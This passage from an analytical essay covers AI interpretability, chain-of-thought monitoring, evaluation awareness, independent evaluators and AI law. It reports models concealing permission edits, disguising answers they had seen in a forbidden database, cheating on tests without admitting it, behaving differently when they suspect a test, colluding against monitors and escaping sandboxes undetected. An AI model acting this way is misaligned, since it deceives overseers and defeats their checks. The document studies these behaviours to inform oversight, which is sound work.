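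Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that can only partly read each other. They ran a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that a signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, all of them defected at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

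They also prove a less encouraging result for people who hope to read a superintelligence. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are the same as if neither could read anything. Testing a system from outside has this weakness, because a system that can tell tests from real use can behave well in tests and differently in real use.

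Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between programs mainly as a danger. Some safety schemes have AI systems check one another and report misbehaviour, but the systems may agree not to report it. Greater transparency between the systems made this collusion easier to sustain in the experiments. Brin's method of dividing the powerful could therefore fail if rival superintelligences could read one another well and people could read none of them.

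Program equilibrium also assumes that each side can hurt the other by defecting. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) drops this assumption. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps everything, and the recipient can do nothing about it. Each player's strategy is a short written document that the dictator can read, and a language model works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass entered nine strategies in a tournament where each played both roles against every other. A strategy of treating others as they would treat you came first, and a strategy of always keeping everything came last.

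Cooperation between such unequal players is encouraging, but it depended on two features of the game. Money had diminishing returns, so sharing reduced the dictator's satisfaction by 0.68 units and raised the recipient's by 3.43. The dictator also might be the recipient in a later round, so it benefited from having a strategy that others would want to reward. Glass suggests that people will treat an AI system better if they can establish that it is willing to cooperate than if they can't read it, which is plausible while people still decide what it gets. But a superintelligence that was sure it would never be the recipient would have no selfish reason to share, however well the two sides could read each other, because it would get 4.11 units by taking and 3.43 by sharing.

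## Whether interpretability lets humans read the system

Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code need code they can follow. An AI model is also a file that its developer can open, which at first seems to reverse the resident's one-sided position. The developer has all the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can record each intermediate result. The developer can also copy the model, run the copy a thousand times with one word of the request changed, or delete part of it and see what goes wrong. Nobody can do this to a person. The city's system may have years of the resident's messages, but it cannot replay her decision about a job with one circumstance changed.

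Even so, the developer may not know why the system held back her vacancy. Interpretability research tries to explain such decisions by examining the numbers inside a model to work out what it computes.

### Why having every number is not enough

Nobody wrote down the steps that a language model follows. Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to make the model's output slightly better. The resulting model works, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how. Müller calls this "standard" opacity, and a court order cannot remove it.

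When the model runs, it turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers then change. Anyone with access can print the list, but a single number in it rarely stands for a single thing. Models represent far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so they spread each concept across many numbers in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. Similarly, biologists have had the human genome sequence for more than twenty years and still can't say what most of the differences between people's genomes do.

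"Reading" the system could mean finding out what it is computing, such as whether it contains an estimate that the resident will accept the first job offered. It could also mean finding out why the system acted. The system could have that estimate and still have held back the vacancy for another reason, such as an arrangement with the employer. Or it could mean finding out what the system will do in circumstances that have not come up yet, such as a council vote to shut it down.

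The resident mainly needs to know why the system made a decision in order to contest it. The council needs to know what the system will do next in order to decide whether to keep it running. Future behavior is harder to find out, because rerunning a model shows only what it does in situations someone thought to try.

### From activations to words

The simplest tool is a probe, which tests activations for one kind of information. Researchers collect activations from labelled cases, such as honest and deceptive answers, and find a direction that separates the two groups. For a list of activations **a**, the probe computes the score **w · a** + b, where the direction **w** and the number b are fitted to the labelled cases. It flags the activations when the score passes a threshold.

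In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this kind of probe on one of Meta's Llama models. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary conversations raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests.

A probe that catches at least 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones would still raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million conversations the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The probe also shows only that the activations contain information about deception, which the model might not be using. Probes also need labelled examples. Researchers can tell a model to lie and record what happens,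 but nobody has examples of lies that a superintelligence chose to tell.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original list from the features. In a common version, training minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ × (the sum of the features' strengths),

where **â** is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and give it a name. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an autoencoder that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. Its features included "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These names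 are the researchers' interpretations, though, and the copy is never perfect, so anything the features leave out goes unread.

Attribution graphs come closer to explaining why a model produced a particular output, because they trace how features influence one another on the way to it. In an example from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas contributing to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas features helped cause the original answer.

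The same paper shows why asking the model is no substitute for interpretability. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. But the interpretability method is laborious, and it gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

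Features and graphs still need a specialist to read them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces ordinary sentences, using three copies of the model. Researchers take an activation from the first copy, which they leave unchanged. The second copy turns the activation into a short text, and the third rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Researchers train the second and third copies together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the method unsupervised because nobody has to tell the copies what a correct explanation looks like. In one example, the text showed that a model partway through a couplet was already planning to end it with "rabbit".

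A close rebuild shows that the text carries the right information for another copy of the model, but not that a human reader will understand the text the same way or that every sentence in it is true. Anthropic found that the explanations sometimes contain made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the conversation, but can't check an invented motive that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long transcript.

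### Looking for a motive that someone planted

Researchers can't easily test interpretability tools on real hidden motives, because they don't know whether a model has any. So they plant one in a model and ask other people to look for it.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the first of these auditing games. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it expected the training scoring system to favour, including things no user wanted, and to hide this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

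The experiment had only four teams, but it supports the view that access gives examiners a real advantage. It is less clear how much of that advantage came from reading the model's internals. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by leading auditors to the training data used to plant the objective. A hidden motive that nobody planted might not come from any identifiable set of documents.

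In 2026 Anthropic therefore made the game harder. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, the auditor had to find that motivation without access to the training data. It won between 12% and 15% of the time with the tool that turns activations into sentences, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

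That is at least a fourfold improvement at reading a motive directly, which no earlier tool in the experiment could do regularly. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the model was small and its motive was strong enough to produce dozens of visible symptoms.

The tools have produced more striking results in particular incidents. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which an early version of Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the code and presented the removal as innocent tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and the sentence tool described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read. It then gave a range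 it called "tight but not implausibly tight", and the internal reading mentioned that an exact answer would look suspicious.

In cases like these, researchers can partly explain why a model acted as it did, even when its conduct and its own account looked harmless. The resident would have much better grounds for a complaint if her city had comparable readings from the moment its system held back the vacancy. But the researchers had already noticed something odd and knew where to look, while the resident doesn't know that a vacancy existed. Anthropic also considered such cover-ups extremely rare and thought the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

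### What models write before they act

Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. Because it is in words, it takes far less work to read than activations. Its value depends on its faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

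Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers test for it by altering the model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They can cut the text short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text.

In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models exam questions with a hint about the answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

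These percentages probably make written reasoning look worse than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Similarly, a person who glimpses the answer to a sum before working it out may still write down steps that led them to it.

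A monitor needs to see only enough of a model's reasoning to notice when something is wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the term monitorability for the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning helps a monitor most when a model cannot do a difficult task without writing, because the model then has to put its plan where others can read it.

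That condition is becoming less common. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their steps. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes.

Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. A March 2026 study of 13 models measured how often they could follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word while solving a problem. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives scores from 0.1% to about 15.4%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on reasoning of moderate length, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure what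 a model can do on request, so they give little indication of how often it would shape its reasoning unprompted. Models still struggle to leave something out consistently over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both changes to ordinary features of AI development. Models get better at reasoning without writing when they start out better at predicting text, and with some changes in design. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If that is right, models can become less readable even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

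A model can also give invalid reasons for its actions. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning might have attributed the attack to an honest mistake about whether the targets were real.

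Asking a model afterwards what it did is not much better. AISI ran five leading models through 475 security tests each, and every model cheated on some. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about the cheating, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning at the point where they cheated.

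More text can mislead the reader. In one simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not report the number of records or explain the difference, so generalising from this result would be rash. In some tests by other researchers, the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone had not revealed. Still, plausible explanations can discourage people from investigating further, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at writing them.

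### Models that notice the test

Suppose the city's engineers want to see how the system would respond to a council vote to shut it down, so they stage one. If the system detects that the vote is staged, they may learn only how it behaves in tests.

Developers who test a model, like Bentham's inspector, rely on those they watch being unable to tell when they are being watched. This works less well when the model can often tell. Exame reports an OpenAI study of six models in November 2026. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work.

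Anthropic used its sentence tool on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The readings showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. This is probably the strongest argument for reading a model's internals, because researchers could not have detected the suspicion from what the model did or wrote.

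A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes good safety results harder to interpret, as Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also voiced suspicion of testing more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The Macedonian site Denar, in *Anthropic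 шокираше*, quotes the company as expecting the difficulty to grow with future models.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the newer model is better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. A small outside experiment suggests that recognition matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, an obvious test would have revealed about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

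A model's suspicion that it is being tested would do no harm if the model acted the same way without it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for saying almost nothing about it. The report says that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but not whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

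Researchers with access to a model's internals can, in principle, find out whether its good behaviour depends on suspecting that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers have weakened the internal patterns associated with this suspicion in earlier models and watched whether behaviour got worse, which no psychologist could do with a suspicious volunteer. However, the experiment depends on how well they identify the patterns. If they miss some, they may wrongly conclude that the model's good behaviour never depended on suspicion.

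AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of pre-release test runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

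AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but it saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

### Amodei's scan and Nanda's doubts

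Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this research in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie, deceive or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he worried that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive first.

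The strongest part of Amodei's argument is that interpretability could check a model independently of its training. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well, which it could do either by being safe or by only appearing safe. A scan that played no part in training would be a separate check, because the model would not have been trained to pass it. This limits how developers can use the scan, since if they kept adjusting a model until its readings looked clean, they might only teach it to produce clean readings.

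Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thought current methods were unlikely ever to be reliable enough to show that a superintelligence was safe. They make errors that are hard to measure, they miss part of what a model represents, and finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none. He did not think testing behaviour from outside would be reliable either, since a capable system could see through the tests. He recommended using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

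The 2026 auditing game illustrates Nanda's point about finding nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden motive is

0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) = 0.17 / 0.97 ≈ 17.5%.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the clean audit. A positive finding is more informative, because researchers can test it by altering the pattern they found and seeing whether the behaviour changes. So although a tool that usually fails could hardly ever give the council a good reason to stop worrying, it may still be worth running on every model because it would sometimes give them a good reason to use the switch.

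The two positions have since moved closer together. In December 2025 Nanda's team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to methods it could test on practical safety problems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still gives interpretability an important role, but alongside training, monitoring and legislation. Consistent with this, Anthropic's pre-release checks of Mythos Preview combined the sentence tool with several other kinds of evidence. Whether a reliable scan is possible in time remains in dispute. The results so far favour Nanda's position, because although Anthropic's tools improved considerably between the two auditing games, the models became better at reasoning silently and at spotting tests over roughly the same period.

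Anthropic's safety case depends partly on whether humans can read its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that Mythos 5.2 weakened both arguments, and that Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought other evidence was sufficient. thezvi mostly agrees, but fears that a company that reviews only the changes since its last model may dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

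### Who is doing the reading

If these methods worked well on the city's system, the engineers could read it, but the resident still could not. She supplies the data and is subject to its decisions, while a company she did not choose examines the activations.

The resident can read what the company publishes, but she has little means of checking it. The report on Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to Transformer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some of the main results depend on internal tests, private methods or computing budgets that outsiders do not have. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI or Google on some matters. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a website where the public can use the sentence tool on several open-weight models.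 That is useful for researchers and curious amateurs, but it does not let the resident look inside the system that chooses her doctor.

Developers also have different purposes from residents. They look for signs that a model is deceiving them, escaping its sandbox or cheating on a task. A system that held back vacancies from residents because its owner wanted it to would pass all these checks. Whether outside examiners could read the system on the residents' behalf is a separate question.

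Reading the system can also expose the resident further. When the system makes a decision about her, its activations contain what it has inferred about her health, money and habits. An engineer who translates those activations into sentences may learn things about her that the system would never have put in writing. Similarly, visitors who came to check on the inspector in Bentham's proposed prison would also have seen the prisoners.

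The developer's advantage is still useful to her. People may not need to understand everything about a system to control it. A method that reliably detected when the system was calculating which complaints might lead to a shutdown would help the council a great deal. That seems more realistic than learning to read the whole system, although engineers would need good examples of the calculation to build a detector, and a way to know if the system had started to do it differently.

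A superintelligence would make even narrow aims like this harder to achieve. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and recognising what they have in common. If a system used concepts that no human has, researchers might find no name for them, or choose a familiar name that was slightly wrong. The sentence tool would have similar difficulty putting such concepts into words. It also relies on a copy of the model to explain the model, so people would depend on one superintelligence's account of another, with no independent way to check whether it was true.

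## Audits and examiners who read the system on the public's behalf

Most residents will never inspect a model, however much access a company gives them. Even keen readers notice the effort. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for how much it reveals, but also notes that it is another 186 pages to get through. If residents are to examine the system at all, someone else will probably have to do most of it for them. Under this reciprocity by proxy, the system reads the resident, an examiner reads the system, and the examiner reports to the resident or to someone acting for her.

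Restaurant inspection works roughly like this. Diners don't tour the kitchen, but an inspector does, and the owner doesn't get to pick the inspector. The inspector can open the fridges and read the cleaning records, the owner can't hide the result, and the local authority can close the place. Any arrangement for examining an AI system has to settle the same four questions:

- Who chooses the examiner?
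- What may the examiner see?
- Who can block publication?
- What follows from a bad finding?

An examiner who sees only a system's outputs can test how it responds to invented cases. An examiner with access to the system's internals can also use interpretability tools to investigate what it is computing. Company records show what the owners told the system to do and how they reacted to earlier warnings. If the city's system holds back job vacancies because its owner has a deal with an employer, the evidence may be in an email but not in the model's weights.

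### Six examiners inside Anthropic

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for years, mostly from outside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators within the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that people with roughly an employee's access can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to staff. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, were the first to get such access.

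In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who act as a proxy for the public and publish evidence and conclusions.

METR's staff get company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a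 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed some hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, ten days before the announcement. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

A separate METR review, published in November, shows how redaction can limit what the public sees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic supplied internal data for the review and let METR interview its researchers. But the terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a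 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details could show competitors how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worried METR. This reasonable argument would justify a good deal of secrecy at any leading AI company. But the cuts also leave the public relying largely on METR's reputation.

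The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR can publish an unfavorable finding, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it. Criticism may still be enough when the company is willing to listen. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found part of an earlier risk report did not support its conclusion. It then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

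According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest differences are that a bank does not choose its examiners and that the regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client. A small nonprofit that examines only two or three companies might find it harder to offend one of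 them, even if it takes no fee.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed in November with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals during training.

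As at Anthropic, the company chose its examiners. The terms for three of the teams differ in other ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or duration** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **What they may see** | About what internal risk teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
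| **What the company can keep out of print** | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, and some of what staff say | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| **What the examiners can say about limits** | That they dispute a redaction | How redactions and refusals affect their conclusions | What access they requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected their conclusions |

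Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower subject than METR had proposed.

Critics object most to the limits on assessors' access to staff and their messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it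 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also faces limits on publishing what it hears. If, for example, an engineer mentions over lunch that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm a statement that would embarrass it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

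thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help for the company than to reading on the public's behalf.

Examiners also need time. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers investigated and got six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.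 (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

On the fourth question, OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage over a purely private evaluation because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, reports testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. A bad finding could therefore reach people with the power to act on it, even a finding about an unreleased model that the public will never hear about. But the public has no say in what the committee does and no way of knowing whether it acted.

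### The people examiners talk to

Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing." That depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give different accounts of why they were dismissed. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct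 went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, and the three researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang describes the message to remaining staff as a warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups could be fired next.

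Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong also doesn't know what is safe to tell Apollo. The dismissals could therefore make staff more guarded even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Clear written rules about what employees may tell examiners would reduce this problem, and so would an independent body to hear disputes about the rules.

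### Opening the company and opening the system

All of these arrangements exist because companies agreed to them. Laws can impose similar duties. Such duties can open the company, so that outsiders can learn what it planned, knew and did, or open the system, so that outsiders can find out what it computes or why it made a decision.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly makes the company more transparent, rather than its AI systems. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with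 the authority to address them. It does not mention reports to private evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the same danger might not be protected.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Because the fine is for hiding an incident rather than causing one, a developer could report every incident on time and publish an accurate account of a dangerous model without breaking a disclosure rule.

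Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. Developers could not let these audits lapse, as they can with a voluntary pilot. Checking whether a developer followed its published framework would show how the company behaves, and running new tests on its models would begin to show how the system behaves. Financial auditing gives some reason for caution about who pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning slightly more from other work for Enron than from the audit.

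Opening the company to inspection would help the resident if its owner had told the system to hold back vacancies, but much less if the system had worked out that strategy by itself and nobody at the company knew.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what she needs. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone, in ways they consider harmful, and that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it is debatable whether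 the amendment postponed it too. But because the right depends on the high-risk category, people probably can't count on using it before December 2027.

EU data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, so a complicated formula is not enough. The company could instead show how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose to the customer.

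### Whether explaining to a delegate is enough

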